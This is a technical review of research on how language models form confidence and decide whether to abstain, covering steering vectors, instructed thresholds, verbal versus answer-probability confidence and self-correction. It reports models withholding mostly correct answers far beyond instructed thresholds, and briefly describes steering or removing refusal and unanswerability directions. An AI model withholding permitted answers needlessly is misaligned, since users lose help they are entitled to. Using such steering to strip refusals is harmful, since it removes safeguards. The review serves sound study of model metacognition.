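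The steering vector has a related weakness. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had nearly abstained on most of these questions. The vector therefore runs from questions on which Gemma nearly abstained to questions it clearly answered. It probably contains information about confidence, because the groups differed mostly in confidence in the best answer, but it would also contain any general tendency to abstain.

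The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In Phase 2, each drop of 0.1 in Gemma's Phase 1 confidence was associated with about 1.75 times the odds of abstaining. At that rate, confidence would have to drop by about 0.29 to raise abstention from 28% to 66.5%. Gemma's average confidence in the best of the four real answers was about 0.49, so this drop would take it to 0.20, which is impossible because the best of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25. The calculation is rough, and the true relation is probably steeper because Phase 1 confidence is an imperfect measure of confidence in Phase 2. Still, it suggests that steering did more than lower confidence in the ordinary way.

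A better measure would exclude the score for abstaining. The researchers already calculated confidence among the four real answers alone when they compared Phases 1 and 2. The same calculation on the steered runs would show whether Gemma became less sure which answer was right. One could also steer the model in Phase 1, where it cannot abstain, and see whether its confidence changes.

### Doubt or "none of the above"

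The warning in the Phase 2 prompt that some questions might have no right answer means that option 5 can be read as "none of these" as well as "I am not sure". The model could then treat it as a fifth answer and choose the most likely of the five, with no second stage and no threshold. This alternative explanation of abstention is again an inference from the prompt's wording, not a published finding. Similarly, a rat could learn to treat declining as the correct response to noises of medium length.

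Such a model would produce the Phase 2 correlation. Suppose it gives its best answer a probability of 0.30, the other three answers a total of 0.35, and option 5, "none of these", 0.35. It will choose option 5 in Phase 2. In Phase 1, where it has to pick one of the four answers, its confidence is 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. On another question, it gives the best answer 0.60, the other three a total of 0.20, and "none of these" 0.20. It will answer that question in Phase 2, and its Phase 1 confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Low confidence in Phase 1 therefore predicts abstention in Phase 2, although the model never compares its confidence with anything.

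Kumaran later ran an experiment that largely resolves this objection. A model answered a question, then saw the question again with its answer and decided whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. This design is closer to the post-decision wagers that Kepecs and Mainen recommend. One version of the prompt kept the warning about questions with no correct answer, and a neutral version left it out.

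The warning changed how often models abstained, but the link between confidence and abstention did not depend on it. On the factual questions, GPT-4o abstained 72.2% of the time with the warning and 34.6% without it. With either prompt, all four models tested without step-by-step reasoning abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, on both sets of questions. Calibrated confidence also predicted abstention about as well as it predicted correctness under both prompts.

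### Steering with other vectors

Kumaran also built a steering vector that avoids the main flaw in the original. In Gemma 4 31B, he compared activity on two sets of correct answers, the 100 with the highest calibrated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. He recorded this activity immediately after the model's answer, before any prompt mentioned abstaining, so the vector could not include the score for abstaining. He then removed the part it shared with a similar vector for verbal confidence.

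Adding what remained to the model's activity during the later decision still changed how often it abstained. This is better evidence than Phase 3 that a signal related to confidence affects the decision. But the added vector had to be large, at 12% of the size of the residual stream, which is twice the maximum in the earlier study. It is also unclear whether the vector changed the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right or its readiness to stand by an answer.

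That distinction may be important in Gemma 4. The model's activity just after an answer reflects whether it will later abstain much more clearly than whether the answer is right. Simple classifiers using that activity predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The directions the two classifiers used were almost at right angles, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores the two kinds of information separately. A classifier that performs poorly gives only a rough estimate of its direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a rough estimate tends to be nearly at right angles to any other direction.

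Other researchers have controlled abstention with vectors not built from confidence. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions about a passage of text. To build many candidate vectors, they took the models' average activity on questions that could not be answered from the passage and subtracted the average on questions that could. They kept the vector that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". Adding it with enough strength made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing its direction from the models' activity pushed them to answer even when the passage lacked the information.

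Whether a passage contains an answer is a property of the question, but a model should also have low confidence when the answer is missing. Harmful requests separate the property of the question from the model's confidence more clearly, because a model may refuse to explain how to pick a lock even though it could explain it correctly. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built separate vectors for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. They used 64 pairs of prompts for each vector and kept the wording within a pair as similar as they could. For example, one pair consisted of a question about who wrote a real novel and the same question about an invented one.

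In Qwen3 4B, a small open model, each vector also changed abstention on the other kinds of prompt, and Itai and colleagues conclude that the vectors share a common component. Random vectors had no effect, so the result did not come from disturbing the model. The low-margin questions in Phase 3 could have captured such a general direction for declining, which works even when the reason has nothing to do with doubt. The common component could be a shared final step that carries out the decision, with confidence as one of several inputs. In that case, confidence could still cause abstention, but steering the final step would not demonstrate it.

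The vectors in this study had consistently larger effects when Itai and colleagues built them from paired prompts that differed only in the reason for abstaining than when they used unrelated sets of prompts, as earlier work on refusal had done. A similar approach might improve the confidence vector. Researchers could present one question many times with the options in different positions, which changes GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy, and compare the runs with high and low confidence. Both groups would then have the same topic and wording.

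Prompts also affect how much steering changes abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers built a steering vector from questions the model could not properly answer, because they made no sense or the visual evidence was missing, and matched questions it could answer. Adding the vector raised abstention on answerable questions from 0% to 1% under a standard prompt, and from 11% to 54% under a prompt that gave the model more guidance. The prompt in Phase 3 urged Gemma to be careful, which may have made its abstentions unusually easy to shift.

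### Penalties and reasoning models

If models use confidence as the two-stage account describes, they should also abstain more often when the penalty for mistakes is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering as the penalty rose, so they lost more and more points that they could have saved by abstaining. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that models generally use their confidence well. It does not contradict Phase 2, because a model can withhold the answers it is least confident in and still fail to adjust its threshold when the penalty changes.

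The evidence on reasoning models is mostly correlational. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, on four sets of questions of varying difficulty. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. However, where answer probabilities were available, they added little to predictions of abstention in most cases. This may be a measurement problem, because answer probabilities are a poor guide to confidence once a model has reasoned.

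Steering can also change whether a reasoning model abstains. Qwen3 4B can answer with or without reasoning first, and the vectors that Itai and colleagues built had nearly the same effects in both modes. But these vectors were for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, so the result does not show that the model's confidence controls abstention.

All of these experiments concern single questions. An agent working through a long task must also decide whether to check a step or give up on an approach. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that confidence might govern these decisions too. Steering would be harder to use in such tasks because doubt builds up over many steps, and there may be no single point at which to add a vector.

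## Whether models withhold answers at the right level of confidence

A model can withhold its least confident answers and still withhold far too many or too few. It needs both to rank answers by how likely they are to be right and to set the threshold for withholding where the scoring or instructions require. Suppose a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions and 0.6 on another 50. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a withheld one scores 0, so the threshold should be 0.5. Answering everything earns 50 points on average. A model that withholds every answer at 0.6 ranks perfectly but sets its threshold too high, and earns 40. One that ignores confidence and withholds 25 answers from each group earns 25.

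If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the best policy is to withhold every answer with a confidence of 0.6. This earns 30 points, compared with 0 for answering everything. The larger penalty changes the best threshold without changing the best ranking, so a high AUROC cannot show that a model withholds answers at the right level of confidence.

### The threshold models use when nobody sets one

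In Phase 2 of the abstention experiment, the prompt urged caution but gave no numerical threshold. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the threshold GPT-4o was using by fitting a curve to its decisions. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. The curve had a policy temperature of 20 percentage points, which means the model would still abstain on 27% of questions where its confidence was 97%, and answer 27% of those where it was 57%.

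By the cost rule, a threshold of 77% makes sense if an error is about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good (0.77/0.23). The prompt included no costs, so there is no correct threshold to compare the 77% with. The estimate is also uncertain, because the paper's coefficients for a curve with confidence as the only predictor put the threshold at about 56%, which implies that an error is only 1.3 times as bad.

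The other models saw the same prompt, but their thresholds imply very different penalties for error. DeepSeek's threshold was 74.2%, Qwen 80B's was 67.5% and Gemma 3 27B's was 38.4%. Gemma's choices would make sense if an error were only about 0.6 times as bad as a right answer is good. Llama 3.1 70B answered even more readily than Gemma, abstaining on just 4% of questions.

Training may produce some of these differences, though Kumaran and colleagues leave this open. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a training reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining implies a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering, however hard the questions are. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, the threshold falls to 0 and the model should always guess.

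### Telling models where the threshold is

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues gave each model an explicit confidence threshold and instructed it to choose an answer and silently rate the answer's chance of being right from 0 to 100. If the rating was above the threshold, the model should give its answer. If it was below, the model should reply "5" to get advice from an "oracle" model. The researchers used thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, mostly with the same 1,000 questions at each.

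GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right places. With confidence $C$ in per cent, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

If a model followed the instruction exactly, $T_{50}$ would equal $C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. When its confidence was below about 54%, it usually abstained even at a threshold of zero.

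The test is especially clear at low thresholds. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that follows the instruction should never abstain at a threshold of 10%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold.

The scale is the number that multiplies $C$, and the shift is the constant added afterwards. A scale above 1 means that a change in confidence affects the decision more than an equal change in the instructed threshold.

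| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

DeepSeek looks close to ideal, and the paper describes it as essentially well calibrated. But it switched from answering to abstaining very gradually. On these figures, it would abstain 29% of the time when its confidence was 80%, even if the threshold for answering was only 40%.

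The table's $T_{50}$ values also leave out the question-difficulty term in the paper's formula. If difficulty runs from 0 to 1, as the paper defines it, the reported coefficients give a $T_{50}$ of about 96% for DeepSeek and about 62% for Gemma on a question of average difficulty. DeepSeek would then answer too readily, because at 80% confidence it would still usually answer when told to require 90%.

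Gemma's row comes from a different prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect on its decisions. The researchers therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can thus respond to a threshold under a favourable wording, but this result is weak evidence of how it would respond to an ordinary request.

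The way the prompt described abstaining may also have affected the results. It mentioned an oracle that knows all the correct answers and included no penalty for consulting it. If the goal was only to get the question answered correctly, a model had reason to abstain even when its confidence was above the threshold. This might explain some of GPT-4o's caution, but Gemma rarely abstained under the same prompt.

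GPT-4o used its confidence. Adding Phase 1 confidence to a statistical model based on the instructed threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction mainly changed the decision rule and left confidence largely unchanged. Phase 1 confidence cannot establish that confidence was largely unchanged, because GPT-4o produced it before seeing any threshold.

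Higher thresholds also made GPT-4o only slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. Its accuracy rose by about 1.1 points for each 10-point increase in the threshold, or roughly 11 points over the whole range.

### A good ranking with a misplaced threshold

The abstention test in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* shows the difference between the two skills most clearly. Kumaran and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B judge which of two patches had the higher contrast. They then showed it the image, the question and its own answer, and asked whether to give that answer to the user or abstain. They instructed it to abstain if it did not think its answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

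Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. It was right on 99.95% of the answers it gave, compared with 92.2% of all its original answers. But 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct.

The paper calls this policy near-optimal because Qwen mostly withheld the answers with the smallest answer-logit differences. On 91.6% of trials, its decisions matched those of a rule that withholds the lowest-confidence answers. Following the rule exactly would have raised the accuracy of the answers Qwen gave by only 0.05 percentage points. Answer-logit confidence predicted abstention better than image difficulty did (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796).

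This is good evidence about the ranking, but weaker than 91.6% suggests, because two policies that each withhold 87.7% of answers at random would agree on about 78% of trials. If the rule withheld as many answers as Qwen did, it withheld about a third of the answers Qwen gave. Accuracy hardly suffered because most of Qwen's answers were right.

The threshold was far from optimal. Answers with less than a 60% chance of being right are wrong more than 40% of the time, and Qwen was wrong on only 7.8% of all trials. Such answers could therefore make up at most about 20% of trials (7.8/40), even if they included every error. Qwen withheld answers on more than four times that many trials.

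A 60% confidence threshold for answering is right when a correct answer gains 1 point and an error loses 1.5. Under that scoring, answering every question would earn about 80 points per 100 trials, and Qwen's policy would earn about 12.

The researchers had also chosen the 60% figure by trial and error, because more permissive prompts made Qwen answer nearly everything and stricter ones made it abstain on nearly everything. This was a reasonable way to get a mix of answers and abstentions, which they needed to study how these decisions related to confidence. But Qwen may have responded to "60%" as a phrase rather than as a number to compare with its confidence.

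### Giving the model its probability of being right

Qwen might have applied the 60% threshold correctly but greatly underestimated its accuracy. To distinguish a misplaced threshold from a poor estimate, Moon told models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores the threshold, $t$, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. In one test, the prompt contained the model's own answer to one of 50 questions and a stated probability that it was correct, from 20% to 95%. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold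 it at 0.9.

The models barely reacted to the change in threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. A fairly gradual response centred on the right thresholds would score about 0.22, so gradual responses alone do not explain the result. These models failed to apply the threshold even when they did not need to estimate their own confidence.

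In the main experiment, the models had to answer factual questions without this help. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions, which rose to 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed estimate of confidence could justify, such as withholding an answer at one threshold and giving it at a higher one. In the worst case, such inconsistencies affected 40% of the questions. Someone who tested only one threshold, with the extra line in the prompt, might have mistaken the 91% abstention rate for careful use of the rule.

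Larger models seem to do better, but they still abstain at the wrong level of confidence. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models mostly kept answering as penalties rose, and the larger penalties had little effect on their accuracy or reported confidence.

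### Delegating to a teammate

A model can also learn the right threshold from experience. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) designed a game in which a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, trying to maximise the team's correct answers. Before the game, the model sees how often the teammate was right on similar questions. The teammate's accuracy is the threshold because the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher.

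For example, suppose a model is 90% sure on half the questions and 10% sure on the rest, and its teammate is right 70% of the time. Alone, the model would get 50% right. If it answers the first half and delegates the second, the team gets 80%, which is better than either could do alone. A model can get this benefit only if it ranks the questions reasonably well and sets a sensible threshold for delegating.

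Ackerman tested 17 models released between 2024 and August 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Many models tended to choose to answer the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, even after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. But the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was never above 0.3. For models whose answer probabilities were available, the correlation between the decision and how spread out those probabilities had been reached nearly 0.5. The models' choices therefore reflected some information about confidence, but in most models only weakly.

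Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they did adjust the threshold. Some still delegated too little when the teammate had been right on every question in the record, even though the best policy was then to delegate everything. OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer questions themselves. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with a teammate than either did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

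Some models also relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation were signs of questions the models tended to get right.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should decline to answer some questions regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, and others rested on false assumptions or had no known answer.

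Their main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained on questions that called for abstention. Recall cannot separate ranking from threshold placement, because a model that always abstains scores 100%. The researchers therefore also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. Models that rarely abstain without good reason but often answer when they should not probably need to abstain more readily.

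A change of system prompt supports this reading. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the prompt to describe the kinds of question a model should not answer, recall rose without a significant loss of precision. But the description may also have taught the models what counted as unanswerable, so the improvement did not necessarily come from a change in threshold.

Greater ability did not solve the problem. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on recall. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer generally raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

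The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models registered internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it was not.

Models that search for information before answering can also look for more evidence when they are unsure. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows that wording alone can change their decisions. When the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss and by 21 in Qwen3.5. A confident earlier statement in the assistant's own voice lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 points. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may have led it to reply that it could not. The study did not vary the penalty for a mistake or for another search,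 so it cannot show whether these models search more when errors matter more.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model ranks its answers well but doesn't apply the threshold, a separate program can. The program converts each answer's confidence score to a calibrated probability and releases the answer only if that probability meets the threshold, so raising the threshold can never release more answers. According to Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that filtering answers this way, using the models' stated confidence, improved the models' scores.

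Moon tried the same approach with a score from asking a model, in a new conversation, whether its answer was correct. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat letting the model decide whether to answer with the "I abstain" line in its prompt. The advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. Moon calibrated the score for these results using the correct answers to the test questions, which a real system would not have. When Moon calibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the score did worse at 0.75 than the model's own decisions with that line.

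Another option is to train the model to follow thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward that changes with the requested threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and abstaining scores 0. This rewards the model for using the threshold but does not guarantee that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

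Moon tried to train such behaviour into the open model OLMo 3 7B, with limited success. A version trained at two thresholds did not follow new ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions on individual questions still often broke the rule it had been trained to follow.

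## Answer probabilities and stated confidence as separate signals

The experiments on abstention mostly measured a language model's confidence from the scores it gives its possible answers. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. For many commercial models, this stated confidence is the only measure, because their operators do not release the scores. Early results were discouraging. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggests they may have been imitating how people talk.

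If the same decision variable determines both a model's answer and its confidence, its stated confidence should be a noisier measure of what its answer probabilities already measure.

### Asking a model to rate its own answer

After Phase 1 of the abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues ran each model again on the same questions. The new prompt contained the question, the four options and the model's own answer. The model had to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without giving reasoning.

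The last three columns of the table give a pseudo-R² for how well each measure predicted abstention in Phase 2. These predictions also used question difficulty and the other rival measures.

| Model | Correlation of the two measures | AUROC, calibrated | AUROC, verbal | Abstention from calibrated | Abstention from verbal | Abstention from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
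| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

GPT-4o's verbal confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it predicted abstention about as well as calibrated confidence did. In all four models, combining the two measures predicted abstention better than using either alone. This was also true in Phase 4, when the prompt set a threshold, although adding verbal confidence improved the predictions for DeepSeek by only 0.002.

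Poor calibration does not explain these results. The researchers rescaled the ratings to match accuracy on separate questions, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032, and verbal confidence still predicted abstention independently. The low error alone is unremarkable, because replacing every rating with the model's average accuracy would also achieve it.

### Two readouts of one state

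Kumaran and colleagues interpret calibrated confidence as a first-order signal, which comes from the evidence behind the choice. They interpret verbal confidence as a sign of a second-order signal, which comes from a separate evaluation. They add that their results are consistent with this interpretation but do not establish it.

The caution is justified, because two imperfect measures of a single state would also each help predict abstention after accounting for the other. Suppose one internal state, with a variance of 1, determines whether a model abstains. Calibrated confidence is that state plus an error with a variance of 1, and verbal confidence is the same state plus an unrelated error with a variance of 3. The correlation between the two measures is then 0.35, close to the observed values. Calibrated confidence alone explains 50% of the variation in the state, and verbal confidence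 alone explains 25%. Together they explain 57%, so verbal confidence adds to the prediction even though both measure the same state.

Gemma's results, however, are hard to reconcile with this simple version. If correctness and abstention both depended on one state, the noisier measure should predict both less well. Gemma's verbal confidence predicted correctness worse than calibrated confidence did, but it predicted abstention better. Either verbal confidence shares something with the decision to abstain that calibrated confidence lacks, or calibrated confidence contains information about correctness that does not affect the decision.

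The researchers looked for a common source by recording Gemma's activity in Phase 1 at the last token before its answer. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activity. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variation (R²) in calibrated confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. Adding either confidence measure to the activity raised the R² for the other by less than 0.003. Activity at the end of the question, before the options, did not predict either measure.

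They conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal representation. The result for calibrated confidence is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer scores from the activity at this token. The result for verbal confidence is more informative, because nobody had yet asked the model for a rating. But the activity at each token consists of more than 5,000 numbers, so it could contain either two separate signals or one shared state.

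Gemma's activity contained little further information about correctness. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. The information the probe added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). Gemma therefore does not seem to use hidden knowledge of which answers are right when deciding whether to abstain.

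Other models may fail to report information they have. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where verbal confidence was near chance, and interprets the poor ratings as a failure to report an informative internal signal.

### When verbal confidence forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and open-ended trivia questions. Their prompt contained, in order, the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, the rating instructions and a final colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. Because each token can draw only on earlier ones, activity at the line break can reflect the question and answer but not the request for a rating.

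Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. When the researchers replaced the activity at the answer with an average, the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone partly reversed the drop.

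These results could still mean that the line break stores the answer itself, and that Gemma later works out a rating from it. To rule this out, the researchers copied activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect.

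They then blocked attention, the mechanism through which one token uses information from others. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question or the answer changed the first token of the rating on about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed it on about 21%. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve a stored evaluation of the answer instead of computing a new one. This result came from a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also reached the colon through the many tokens in between.

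The stored evaluation contains information beyond the probabilities of the words in the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

Activity just before the answer predicted verbal confidence only weakly in this study (R² of about 0.2), and steering there had no effect. In the multiple-choice experiment, the same position gave an R² of 0.39. The difference in tasks may explain the gap, because a model can evaluate four options before choosing one, but on an open question it has not yet written the answer it will rate. The 0.39 also shows only that the information was present, since Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence at several positions where changing the activity did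 not affect the rating.

### Correctness or commitment

In the experiment where models saw their own answer and then either gave it to a user or abstained, Kumaran subtracted each measure's AUROC for predicting correctness from its AUROC for predicting abstention. For four models without step-by-step reasoning on two sets of questions, the median difference was 0.13 for ten-class verbal confidence and 0.02 for calibrated confidence. For four reasoning models on four sets of questions, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

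Kumaran points out that a model could produce this difference by comparing a noisy estimate of correctness with a threshold. He therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he did the reverse, the remainder of calibrated confidence predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). He concludes that verbal confidence partly measures how ready the model is to commit to an answer, separately from whether the answer is right.

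Subtracting the evidence from verbal confidence cannot distinguish readiness to commit from an error in evaluating the answer. Suppose verbal confidence is the evidence plus an error, and the model abstains whenever this total is too low. The subtraction then leaves only the error, which cannot predict correctness but does predict abstention, because it helped cause the model to abstain. If the model abstains on half the questions, an error with a third of the evidence's standard deviation predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.64, the same as the observed median.

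Kumaran expects that if verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder will predict neither outcome. That would be true if the error affected only the rating. But the model's input includes the same question and answer both when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to abstain, so a mistaken evaluation is likely to affect both. Calibrated confidence comes from an earlier stage, before the model has an answer to evaluate.

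For some combinations of model and question set, the remainder predicted correctness slightly worse than chance. Kumaran treats this as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but it shows only that verbal confidence predicts correctness less well than its correlation with calibrated confidence would suggest. A rating that reflects the less reliable parts of the evidence would produce the same result.

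Steering provides causal evidence that verbal confidence affects abstention separately from calibrated confidence. Besides the vector for calibrated confidence in Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran tested a vector for verbal confidence with the part the two shared removed. Steering towards low confidence with this vector made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. He could not run the same test on Gemma 3 27B because its two vectors were too similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction).

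Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's activity just after an answer fell into two clusters, one matching the answers it would later give and the other matching those it would withhold. He takes this as a nearly all-or-nothing signal that exists before any prompt mentions abstaining. The clusters were about 3.1 standard deviations apart, but the probe's AUROC of 0.94 implies a separation of only about 2.2 if both clusters follow bell curves. Kumaran may therefore have overestimated the gap by measuring it on the same questions he used to find the direction.

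Whichever explanation is right, high stated confidence predicts that a model will keep its answer better than it predicts that the answer is correct.

### Detecting an error

A second-order system should be able to recognise some of its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

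The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted correctness about as well as verbal confidence did (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74). Among wrong answers, however, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (0.48), whereas verbal confidence did (0.74). Activity at the line break after the answer predicted rejection even better (0.96).

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never conclude that its answer was wrong, because it chose the answer it considered most likely. This is true with only two options. But if a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over a dozen towns, "Lyon" is its best answer and also probably wrong. The model can draw both conclusions from the same probabilities, so rejecting an answer does not by itself require a second signal.

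Token probabilities did not predict which errors Gemma rejected, which is better evidence for a separate confidence signal. However, these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model that splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" gives its first token a lower probability, even with no uncertainty about the person.

The activity at the line break also contained some information about which errors Gemma could fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Verbal confidence barely predicted which ones (0.52). A probe on the activity reached 0.61, and the equivalent figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.77. An evaluation that used only the strength of the original answer would have little basis for predicting which errors a model could fix.

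### How models revise answers after advice

Showing a model its own answer can change its confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received a second prompt that either showed or hid its first choice. The prompt also included advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first choice, disagreed with it or was blank.

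Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when its first choice was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the choice was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it. Seeing the earlier choice gave Gemma no new information about the city, so the researchers call its tendency to keep a visible choice a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people.

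They also compared Gemma's confidence after the advice with the confidence given by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model is 80% sure and its adviser is right 70% of the time. Agreement should raise its confidence to 90%, and disagreement should lower it to 63%. Because the fall is larger than the rise even for an ideal reasoner, a larger fall alone does not show a bias. By this standard, the models gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to agreeing advice. The two biases have opposite effects, which may explain why a model can keep an answer persistently and then abandon it when a user objects.

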